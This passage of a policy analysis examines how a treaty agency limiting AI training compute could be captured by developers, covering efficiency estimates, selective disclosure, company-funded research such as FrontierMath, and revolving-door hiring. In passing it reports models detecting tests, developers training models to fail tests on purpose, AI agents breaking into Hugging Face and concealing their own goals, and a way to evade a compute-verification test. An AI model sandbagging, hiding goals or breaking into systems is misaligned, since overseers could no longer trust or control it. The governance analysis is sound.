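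The members settled on a limit of 30% in 2000 for the less dangerous part of the list. The more dangerous part includes PFIB, a very toxic gas that forms as a by-product when factories make fluoropolymers such as Teflon. A strict limit for this part would bring more ordinary chemical plants under declaration and inspection. The members did not agree on one until December 2009, when they exempted mixtures of up to 1%, and of up to 10% where the yearly quantities were small. Until then each government applied its own limit, so a plant that had to declare in one country might not have had to in another.

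Chemical companies did not necessarily cause the delay. Governments disagreed about how easily someone could recover the chemical from a mixture, a fair technical question, but they also had factories to consider. An AI treaty would have one advantage, because it would start with a threshold already in force. But the chemicals did not become more dangerous during the twelve years of argument over a concentration limit, whereas a FLOP threshold would become too generous as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, twelve years of argument would leave the threshold about 530,000 times too high.

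### Who holds the knowledge

Scher and colleagues based their figure of 5,000 researchers at top AI companies on the papers and announcements for six leading models, which together list 2,708 contributors. They raised the number because some companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, publish too little to count. An agency that needed 300 expert staff would have to recruit 6% of the 5,000, which seems manageable.

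The difficulty of recruiting depends on what the agency needs its recruits to know. Scher and colleagues think that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. If there are 500 of them, then 300 recruits would be 60% of the group. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them could check training code or reproduce a published result. Three hundred is less than half a percent of those attendees. An agency could probably staff its inspections from conference attendees, but to judge whether an unpublished technique will work at 10^24 FLOP, it would need a few people who have trained models that large.

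A halt would also end the work many researchers were trained for, and Scher and colleagues recall the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful employment. An agency that began hiring just as frontier training became illegal would find it easier to recruit than any AI regulator does now, though nearly all its best candidates would come from the companies it was about to regulate.

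Developers also have the data. Ho attributes much of the disagreement about the efficiency rate to missing information: companies often do not publish how much compute they used, and there is too little public information on post-training to work out a trend. Outside estimates therefore rely on guesswork and what companies choose to release. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, faced the same gap when modelling whether AI systems could speed up their own development without more chips or people. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate would settle 45% of the uncertainty about such a runaway, more than knowing everything else in the model.

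This advantage would shrink under a treaty. Developers are ahead because they train large models in private, and the draft treaty would end that secrecy. Before starting a training run above 10^22 FLOP, they would have to show the agency their code and data, and they would have to hand over copies of the model on request. Within a few years the agency might know more about lawful training than any single company, since it would see everyone's runs. It would know least at the beginning, when it would also be setting precedents.

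### How incentives change the numbers

So far developers have had little reason to understate progress. Amodei's guess of 4 was above the standard estimate of the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind helped fund, also produced a higher rate than earlier work. A company looks good when its field is moving fast, and no legal limit has depended on these estimates. But under the treaty, a high estimate would become an argument for a lower threshold.

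Developers' interests would differ. Those already ahead might welcome a strict threshold, but a company hoping to train a new model would want the agency to record a low efficiency rate.

Banking shows what can happen when a company's own estimate determines its legal limit. Banks must hold capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses, in proportion to the riskiness of their loans. Under Basel II, standards that an international committee of supervisors published in 2004, a bank could use fixed risk weights or, with its supervisor's approval, use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. Supervisors allowed this because banks knew their borrowers better than officials did. But a lower estimate also let a bank hold less capital and earn a higher return for its shareholders.

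Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined the results in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), using German loan records. Banks there had moved from fixed weights to their own models in stages, so loans under the two systems could be compared. The banks' regulatory estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the fixed weights, yet required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on them, so someone at the bank apparently knew they were risky. Large banks gained most and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks without such models.

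That is mainly evidence of banks gaming a rule. The political scientist Ranjit Lall has argued that large international banks also captured the committee that wrote it, because they reached the committee early, before other groups understood what was at stake. Whether or not he is right, supervisors had accepted a number that they could not easily check from people who profited when it was low. In 2017 the committee added a floor, so a bank's models may no longer push its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the fixed weights would give.

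An AI agency could copy the floor by letting developers' evidence tighten a threshold by any amount but loosen it only up to a set limit. However, it would lack the feedback available in banking, where enough loans go bad every year for researchers to compare banks' predictions with what happened. The agency would not find out from experience that a threshold was too high until somebody trained a dangerous model.

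### Selective disclosure, overload and a shared outlook

A developer can mislead an agency without saying anything false. Suppose a company measures the efficiency rate in ten ways, gets results between 1.5 and 6, and submits only the three lowest, all of which are sound. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, treats such selective sharing as one form of information capture.

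The agency could guard against withheld information by treating missing measurements as evidence of a high efficiency rate. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if a buyer assumes the worst about anything a seller withholds, sellers with good news will disclose it, so silence suggests bad news. For this approach to work, the agency must know which measurements exist and be free to act on its suspicion. A government with a veto may not accept a developer's silence as grounds for a cut.

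The opposite tactic is to supply too much information. In 2010 Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, coined the term "information capture" for the use of excessive information to gain control over a regulator's decisions. US agencies must consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if they overlook an important one. Companies therefore have little reason to limit what they send, and officials cannot safely stop reading. In a later study of 90 US air pollution rules, Wagner and two co-authors found that before the drafts were published, industry had well over a hundred times as many informal contacts with officials as public interest groups did.

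Full disclosure could produce the same problem. The draft treaty requires developers to report all the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which used three times the training compute the treaty would allow, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Three hundred officials reading full time would need over a thousand years to read it all. In practice, they would read the developer's summary, take samples or use software to review the data.

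The evidence for overload in AI policy is mixed. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overloading officials with technical material. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

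Counting citations is only a rough test, however, because a long technical argument can overwhelm a reader without citing anything. Trade associations, which speak for many firms, also cited more legal and government sources than the firms did. Wagner's air pollution study suggests that the important exchanges often happen before anyone asks for comments, and a treaty agency that worked in secret might not ask for comments at all.

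Officials may also come to see the world as developers do. In Kwak's account of cultural capture, based on financial regulators before the 2008 crisis, this happens because officials identify with people like themselves, defer to people with prestige, and listen to people they know. All three influences would be strong in a field with a few thousand leading researchers, many of whom trained in the same laboratories. An official does not feel captured when they think of a medical carve-out as obviously good science and of the objectors as people who have never trained a model.

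Von Knebel writes that the choice of advisers can have a similar effect. When the European Union set up an expert group to write ethical guidelines for AI, only 4 of its 52 members were ethicists, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". Proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of citizens were dropped from the text in favour of what industry representatives called a positive vision.

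AI developers have a strange outlook for a regulated industry, though. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei as putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%, and quote similar warnings from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. An official who absorbed the developers' views would absorb some of that fear, but the more likely danger is that the official would also absorb their confidence that careful people like themselves can manage the risk.

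### When an honest regulator defers

Some economists and political scientists have tried to show exactly when an agency's dependence on industry expertise leads to lenient rules. McCarty's model of complex regulation belongs to a family of models that, at their simplest, compare following the developers with deciding alone. Let b be the gap between the threshold developers want and the one the agency would choose if it knew everything, and let σ be the typical size of the agency's error when it decides alone. If harm grows with the square of the error, the expected harm is b² when the agency follows the developers and σ² when it decides alone. A well-meaning agency will therefore follow them whenever b is smaller than σ.

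In the threshold example, an agency with only public estimates would do better to accept the developers' answer, even if it knew that answer was biased. Measured in powers of ten, the bias b is about 0.9, because the developers' claim leaves the threshold eight times too high. Ho's interval of a factor of 2 to 50 a year compounds over three years to a factor of 8 to 125,000, so σ is about 1.6 if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on the same scale. The expected squared error is then 0.8 if the agency defers and 2.7 if it decides alone. As a field becomes more complex, σ grows and the agency can tolerate a larger bias.

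This calculation assumes that developers know the true rate, which is doubtful if a research ban has changed it. It also assumes that a threshold that is too strict does as much harm as one that is too lax by the same factor. Anyone who thinks a lax threshold could cause extinction should reject that second assumption, and an agency that rejected it would respond to its uncertainty by choosing a low threshold.

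In *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (2014), Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel model a regulator that defers to banks to avoid looking incompetent. Banks search for arguments against tighter regulation, and a sophisticated bank can produce one that the regulator does not understand. The regulator accepts the argument rather than admit this, and weak banks escape the strict rules they needed. More data would not solve the problem, because the regulator is hiding that it does not understand what it has already been told.

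A rule that lets officials admit, without penalty, that they cannot verify something would help. The draft treaty has such a rule for hardware, under which the owner must switch off a group of chips if the agency cannot verify what they are doing. It has no equivalent for arguments. The same principle could apply to thresholds, so that nobody may raise one based on an analysis that the agency's own staff could not reproduce.

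Both models are deductions from assumptions, so they show how a regulator could end up deferring to industry but not how often this happens.

### Whom experts trust to set the limits

Experts already expect this kind of problem. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford asked specialists to rate 98 statements about limits on AI from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They invited 379 people in autumn 2024 and received 166 responses.

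| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | +1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | +1.54 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents rejected company control much more firmly than government control, but they did not want companies or governments to act alone. The draft treaty gives governments alone the final say, contrary to the majority view, although the survey did not ask about a treaty or a ban.

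In the survey, private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute thresholds to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (+0.79). Private-sector respondents were also less worried about the limits of existing tests for dangerous capabilities. Their answers could reflect self-interest, or people who train models may know best how poorly compute predicts danger. A regulator who hears the same view from a developer will have the same trouble telling which explanation is right. Only about a fifth of the sample came from the private sector, so the gap is a rough measure.

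### Ways to reduce the dependence

The most obvious remedy is for the agency to employ its own researchers. Von Knebel warns that regulators short of money and staff rely more on industry for information, and that borrowing experts temporarily can deepen this dependence if the regulator does not learn from them. The agency would need staff who stay for years and do research, because people who only read others' results cannot easily tell which results are missing.

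They would also need computers, and the cost is modest. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used up to 10^18 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about a minute. Checking whether the findings hold at the legal limit takes more computing power. By the draft's figures, a thousand H100s would cost about $31 million and could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 12 days. An agency with such a cluster could test a claim about efficiency itself instead of asking a developer.

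If the agency measured how much more developers could do with the same amount of compute, it would be doing the research it exists to restrict. Its findings would show how to achieve those gains, and national intelligence services would want them. The agency could reduce this risk by testing only methods that developers have already declared, but it would then learn little about methods they have kept secret.

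Requiring developers to disclose information could fill part of that gap. Even the best-equipped public evaluators currently depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute cannot force a company to hand over a model, and that companies can stop cooperating at any time. The draft treaty would give the agency much stronger powers, since it could refuse any run above 10^22 FLOP if it did not get proper access to the data.

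The draft treaty's reporting duty starts with new training runs. The most useful evidence about efficiency would be in companies' pre-treaty records, including those of failed experiments, and in small runs that nobody has to report. Requiring companies to hand over their pre-treaty records when the treaty takes effect, with penalties for gaps, would do more for the agency's independence than more reports on routine training.

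Even with disclosure from developers, inspectors may be unable to establish what a model can do. Rost compares AI evaluation with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and recent models can often detect when they are being tested. Compute is the closest AI equivalent to a centrifuge count. Inspectors could verify that a training run used 10^23 FLOP, much as they verify a quantity of uranium, but they would still have to judge what capabilities that much compute can now produce.

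Taking advice from rival sources would make that judgement safer. The agency could ask developers to criticise one another's claims, since a company that would lose from a competitor's exemption has a strong reason to look for flaws in the case for it. This would not help, though, if all the developers opposed a cut. American and Chinese experts could review the same evidence separately. Universities and nonprofits could add a third view, although many depend on developers for money or computing power. Von Knebel mentions two cheap ways to support outsiders. Canada's energy regulator pays individuals and nonprofit groups to prepare evidence, and two Peruvian regulators publish a table explaining why they accepted or rejected each comment.

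AI tools could do much of the reading, and the agency could hardly manage without them. But the best tools come from the companies under inspection, so the agency would again depend on developers, this time for tools. Tran and colleagues relied on a Google model to find the citations in those comments from companies and others, and on an Anthropic model to classify the harder cases. They checked 623 of the Anthropic model's classifications by hand and found 620 correct, so a careful team can use a developer's tool and check its accuracy for itself.

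That check worked because a person can look at a citation and see what it is. Nobody could check a model's opinion this way, such as an opinion that a new training method was harmless or that efficiency was improving by 1.5 a year. The agency could run openly available models from more than one country on its own machines and compare their answers, but it would be wiser to use the models only for work that its staff can sample and verify, such as searching training data for undeclared material.

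## Research funded by AI companies

Universities and nonprofits could help the agency check what developers tell it, but some of their research funding and many of the models they study come from developers. Funding influence occurs when a sponsor's money or cooperation changes which findings reach decision-makers, even though every finding is honest. An auditor can expose fraud (invented or falsified results) by comparing a paper with the laboratory's records, but the records will look normal if the sponsor only influenced what the laboratory chose to study.

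Food companies have shown how much the choice of research question matters. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study of projects they sponsored, which found that 40% looked at lack of physical activity as a health risk and only 10% looked at highly processed food. Inactivity is bad for people, so the research may be sound and still draw attention away from the companies' products. The same article describes a 2006 overview of drug trials, which found that most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of itself. Even a flawless trial of this kind cannot show whether a rival's drug works better.

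A company can also attach conditions to access, for instance by sharing an unreleased model with researchers only if they let the company read the paper first. It can also publish selectively. In 2009, Swaroop Vedula and colleagues used internal documents from lawsuits to examine 20 company trials of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, for uses that regulators had not approved. Only 12 had been published, and 8 of those reported a different main outcome from the one in the trial's plan.

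A company can sometimes influence the research it funds without doing anything. A laboratory head who needs money for five salaries next year knows which result would please the company, and may, without quite noticing, choose a research question that is less awkward for it.

### What drug trials show

Medicine has the best measurements of funding influence, because it has thousands of similar trials and most declare who paid. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, combines evidence from 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

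The table gives the main results as risk ratios. Each is the rate among company-sponsored studies divided by the rate among the other studies, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Finding | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
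| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

Suppose 50 of every 100 independent trials favour the drug. At a ratio of 1.27, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored trials would favour it. Even if sponsorship caused the whole difference, it would account for only 14 of those 64 favourable results, and a reader couldn't tell from the ratio which 14 they were.

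Sponsorship may not have caused the whole difference. Trials were not assigned to sponsors at random, and companies may fund drugs that already look likely to work, while public funders take on more doubtful ones. That would raise the ratio without biasing any trial's results. Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger claim than this kind of comparison can support. They rate the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

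The fourth row is harder to explain innocently. A better drug should improve both a trial's results and its conclusions, but the conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies did. The last row suggests that careless methods were not the reason, since company-sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment) and about as well on the other standard checks. An agency that accepted any study with sound methods would miss whatever produced the difference.

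The size of the effect varies too much between fields for anyone to apply 1.27 to AI. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that in surgery, only five of eleven studies found an association between sponsorship and positive results. Research on drinks shows a much stronger association. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with 7 of the other 19.

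In AI research, it is also not obvious which results favour a company, because high scores help to sell a model today but would count against its developer under the treaty.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with at most 2% for earlier models. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for the work.

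Epoch AI's contract for the FrontierMath benchmark required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could publicly name OpenAI as its sponsor. OpenAI gave permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, and Epoch then disclosed the funding. In January 2025, after complaints, Epoch explained who owned the problems and who could see them in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see the questions and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

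OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems, as Epoch acknowledged in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but would not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test on the withheld problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured its score at about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, and the released model was not the one from December, so the result does not show that OpenAI cheated.

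Epoch apologised for poor communication and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. It has since become much more open. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists its work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic by year and subject, and Epoch requires full editorial independence over anything it publishes. The page gives amounts for nearly all large donations but none for company contracts. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, accounts for about $48 million of the listed donations, so company money is probably a small share of Epoch's funding, but readers cannot confirm this without the contract amounts.

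The agency would have practical reasons to care about who funds research. Epoch makes no policy recommendations, but it says it might, for example, estimate how many developers a compute threshold would affect and note that keeping the number small means raising the threshold. That finding would be useful and true, and a developer could immediately quote it to argue for a higher threshold. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

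The agency would have to keep both the questions and the solutions to its tests secret. Withholding only the solutions, as Epoch did for the 50 problems, prevents a company from training a model on the answers to inflate its score. But a developer facing a treaty threshold would want a low score, and it could train a model to fail the questions without having the solutions.

Exclusive access also limits who can find mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems (42%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch lists a FrontierMath data audit among its 2026 projects with OpenAI, so the sponsor may have helped repair the test. Rival developers could not have checked the private problems.

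### Company money in a government fund

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems act as people intend. *The Alignment Project*, published by the institute, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers, alongside British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropies. This mix of funders makes it less likely that any one company controls the research.

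The fund started in July 2025 with £15 million and had reached £27 million by the time the UK AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants. More than 800 applicants competed for them, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the finalists, according to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The announcement gives no figures for the other three companies.

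The written terms leave room for influence. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* for the 2025 round allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, and requires for-profit applicants to accept extra terms set by the funders. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence selection and only pays for more projects that experts have already vetted. That is believable, since OpenAI joined late in the round. Anthropic and Amazon had been members from the start, but there is no evidence that either used its scoring rights to favour or block any applicant.

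The choice of questions matters more here than the scoring. The guidance gives priority to preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and to designing systems that do not attempt them. Developers need answers to both questions to sell more capable systems. A treaty agency would also need to know how to detect a hidden training run, which neither question covers. The British government had its own reasons for choosing these subjects, so the choice does not prove company influence. But if companies add money only to programmes they find useful, research on making AI safe to build will grow faster than research on enforcing a halt.

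Researchers who hope for another grant have little information about future funding. The Institute no longer expects to run a similar programme in 2026, although it plans other academic grants. A laboratory that used its first grant to hire staff could then find it hard to refuse a direct offer of funding from one of the companies.

### The UN panel's donors and evidence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already advises governments. The UN General Assembly set it up in August 2025 and appointed its 40 experts the following February. Tony Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments broadly agreed the panel should be independent of large technology companies, although four of the experts have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

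The UN Scientific Panel on AI's preliminary report, published in July 2026, names its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy built on the fortune of eBay's founder. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the report gives no amounts or conditions for this funding, does not separate cash from in-kind support, and includes no declarations of members' personal interests. They state that these omissions are not evidence of capture. The panel's *FAQ* explains that members must disclose their interests and that the UN does not review or approve the findings, but disclosing interests to the UN does not make them public.

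Tucker and colleagues also complained about the panel's evidence. The panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it then relied heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and groups close to them. They wanted the panel to explain how it had corrected for this. None of the named donors is an AI developer, so returning every donation would not have solved this problem.

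In September the UN Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's findings, including that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. A panel that served developers would hardly have chosen that message. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also founded LawZero, a nonprofit with a grant from the Alignment Project, a fund that OpenAI supports. That grant evidently did not prevent the panel from reaching harsh findings about an OpenAI incident.

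Four days later the British news site Byline Times reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026). The article describes close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links are common in AI safety, where some of the largest philanthropists were early investors in these companies. The July criticism was also connected to the panel's funding, because its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, which it disclosed below the article.

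### An accurate test that favours its sponsor

Suppose the agency needs a test of whether a chip is training a model or running one for customers, and an AI developer pays a university laboratory to build it. The distinction determines how much computing counts towards a threshold, because the draft treaty lets companies keep running existing models. The laboratory's test measures data traffic between chips, which is heavy when thousands of them train a model together because they must keep combining their results.

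It tries the test on 500 training jobs and 500 customer jobs, identifies 495 of each correctly, and publishes everything. No other team has a validated test, so the agency adopts this one.

All 500 training jobs used the standard method, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. The sponsor has moved on to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training process strengthens whatever worked. Making the attempts involves nearly the same computation as answering customers, and it needs little traffic between chips. If attempts take up 90% of the arithmetic, the test counts only the remaining 10% as training. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the legal maximum, would register as 5 × 10^23, which the agency may approve. The test would count the whole run of a rival that used the standard method.

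Every published number is true, and the sponsor may have supplied standard jobs because the laboratory asked for them, in which case Carpenter and Moss would not call the outcome capture. The harm to the treaty could still last, because data centres would already have installed the equipment and either government can veto a change of verification method.

### Paying for research without choosing it

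Preregistration means filing a study's plan publicly before collecting data, so that readers can see if the researchers later drop an inconvenient measurement. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large US government-funded heart trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, once registration had become normal. Other practices changed in those years too, so registration may explain only part of the drop. Registration alone would not help in the chip example, because the laboratory would register a plan to test 500 standard training jobs and then do exactly that. Someone from the agency would have to read the plan and insist on testing other kinds of jobs.

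Replication has the same limitation. A second team paid to repeat the study on the same jobs would probably get 99% again. The agency should instead pay people to try to defeat the test with jobs they choose themselves. It could start cheaply with a few chips, but traffic in a very large cluster would need testing at that scale.

Both remedies begin after a sponsor has picked the research question, whereas a compulsory levy lets somebody else pick it. Italy has required drug companies to pay 5% of their spending on promoting medicines to doctors into a fund for independent research, and the national medicines agency selects the studies. An AI levy would be easy to calculate because the verification agency would keep a register of chips. A 1% charge on the price of the chips in one 100,000-chip data centre would buy a thousand H100s for research.

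An independent board would need to control the money, and companies would ask for seats on it. Tying research income to the number of chips is also risky, because the board would lose money whenever the agency shrank the industry. Governments could avoid this by fixing the research budget first and then dividing the bill among companies. The levy should fund only research, so that states continue to pay the agency's salaries.

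The Health Effects Institute in Boston has used joint funding since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry each pay roughly half of its core budget for research on air pollution, and its directors are independent of both. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, a separate committee reviews the results, and the Institute publishes them whether or not they suit the sponsors.

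The Institute's best-known test came after Harvard researchers linked fine particles in the air to earlier death. Industry groups attacked the finding when the government used it to justify stricter limits in 1997, and the researchers would not release confidential health records. Both sides agreed to let the Institute check the work. Its team got access to the data, reanalysed them and in 2000 largely confirmed the original finding. That result went against the interests of the car makers, who had paid half the cost.

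Joint funding deals with the chip problem better than the other models, though one success does not show that it always works. A committee with no stake in any developer would write the specification for the test, and an expert in reinforcement learning would probably notice what was missing. The separate reviewers would have another chance to catch it. For the treaty, Washington, Beijing and the developers could share the cost. Tucker and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for the UN panel, in which donors would pay into a common pool so that no government funds a particular piece of work.

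Car makers could not prevent scientists from measuring the air, but a committee for AI research would need examples of real training jobs, which developers might prefer to keep private.

### The cost of refusing

Turning down company money would leave some useful research undone. Epoch approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. The Alignment Project's grants average about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution to the fund pays for roughly 12 projects. Without it, some good researchers would have had to study something else, and the agency might one day have needed the work they gave up.

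Other donors or a levy could replace AI companies' funding. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22.7 million, three times what OpenAI put into the whole Alignment Project. Access to the companies' models is much harder to replace. OpenAI argues that independent researchers struggle with work that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power, though it says companies have no advantage in many other kinds of research. An agency that ignored every study done with a company's cooperation would discard much of what is known about the newest models.

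The draft treaty would let the agency demand code, data and models without accepting developers' conditions, but it gives outside researchers no such right. If governments extended this right to scientists the agency appointed, developers could no longer set conditions on their access either. The agency's secrecy rules would still apply, so these scientists might be able to report a flawed test to the agency but not to their colleagues.

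## Staff moving between AI companies and the agency

Outside scientists could check individual tests, but permanent staff would have to read the code, rule on exemptions and visit data centres. Many of those staff would come from frontier developers and could later return to one at a much higher salary than the agency could pay.

Staff movement in either direction can create conflicts of interest. A recruit from an AI developer brings friendships and habits of thought from the company, and perhaps shares in it. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Someone who moves back and forth may have both conflicts at once, especially if they return to the same company.

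American insurance regulation gives an idea of how common these moves can be. Each state has a commissioner who supervises insurers, and *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) traced the careers of 271 commissioners between 2000 and 2018. About 34% had worked in the industry before taking office and 37% went to work in it afterwards, but only 16% did both. More than half of those who later joined the industry had therefore not worked in it before, so a ban on hiring from the industry would not have applied to them.

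In *Navigating the Revolving Door*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) followed roughly 500 officials who led US federal agencies with the power to issue fines. Many had switched between government and business several times, and those who switched more often were more likely to reach senior positions in private firms.

### Four ways a move could matter

The traditional fear is that an official goes easy on a firm in return for a job. Tenekedjieva quotes a former insurance commissioner who said that many colleagues consider the post "an audition for a better-paying job". De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. Trading leniency for a job doesn't need one, because both sides can infer what to expect from the industry's past hiring.

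But if a firm wants to hire former officials because they are good at regulation, the best way for an official to attract an offer is to be visibly competent, which could mean bringing difficult cases and finding problems that others missed. The same incentive could also lead officials to favour complicated rules, because complexity makes their knowledge more valuable.

Selection is another possibility. Some officials already believe in the industry's work, so they would be lenient from their first day and happy to take an industry job later, even if the prospect of that job never influenced their decisions. Finally, an official may act properly in office and cause problems only after leaving, by using old contacts and inside knowledge to help a new employer.

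| Mechanism | Behaviour in office | What else should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency in exchange for a job | Softer on likely employers than on other firms | The effect grows when those firms are hiring |
| Showing skill to attract employers | Stricter or more accurate, perhaps with more complicated rules | More officials leave for industry when enforcement is tough |
| Selection of people who share the industry's views | Softer on the whole industry from the start | Little change when hiring rises or falls |
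| Contacts and knowledge used after leaving | Possibly no change | Firms fare better with the regulator once they have hired its staff |

These mechanisms can operate together, and the first two push in opposite directions. If half of the staff who left an agency had been lenient and the other half strict, their average strictness would look normal.

### Officials who favoured their next employer

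The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years for the law firms that file inventors' applications. At 2024 rates, an examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly qualified patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. The cover sheet on each decision names the law firm and the examiner, so each knows who the other is.

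*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links 1.02 million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. The patent office granted 63% of the applications. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firm that eventually hired them than for other firms, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6%.

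Tabakovic and Wollmann offer several pieces of evidence against the explanation that examiners approve a firm's applications because they think highly of it, and later want to work there for the same reason. The patent office distributes applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners could not pick out the easy ones from a favourite firm. Examiners who left were also generous to other firms in their eventual employer's ZIP code, where they might also have applied for jobs. They favoured firms near their old university, where people often look for work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

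Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21 to 27% fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that the examiners' leniency let weaker inventions through.

The timing fits too. The future employer's advantage averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 in strong years. Staying on good terms with a law firm is worth more when firms are hiring, whereas an examiner's honest opinion of the firm has no obvious reason to change with the national job market. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not allege any secret bargains, and none are needed if examiners avoid annoying firms where they may soon apply for a job.

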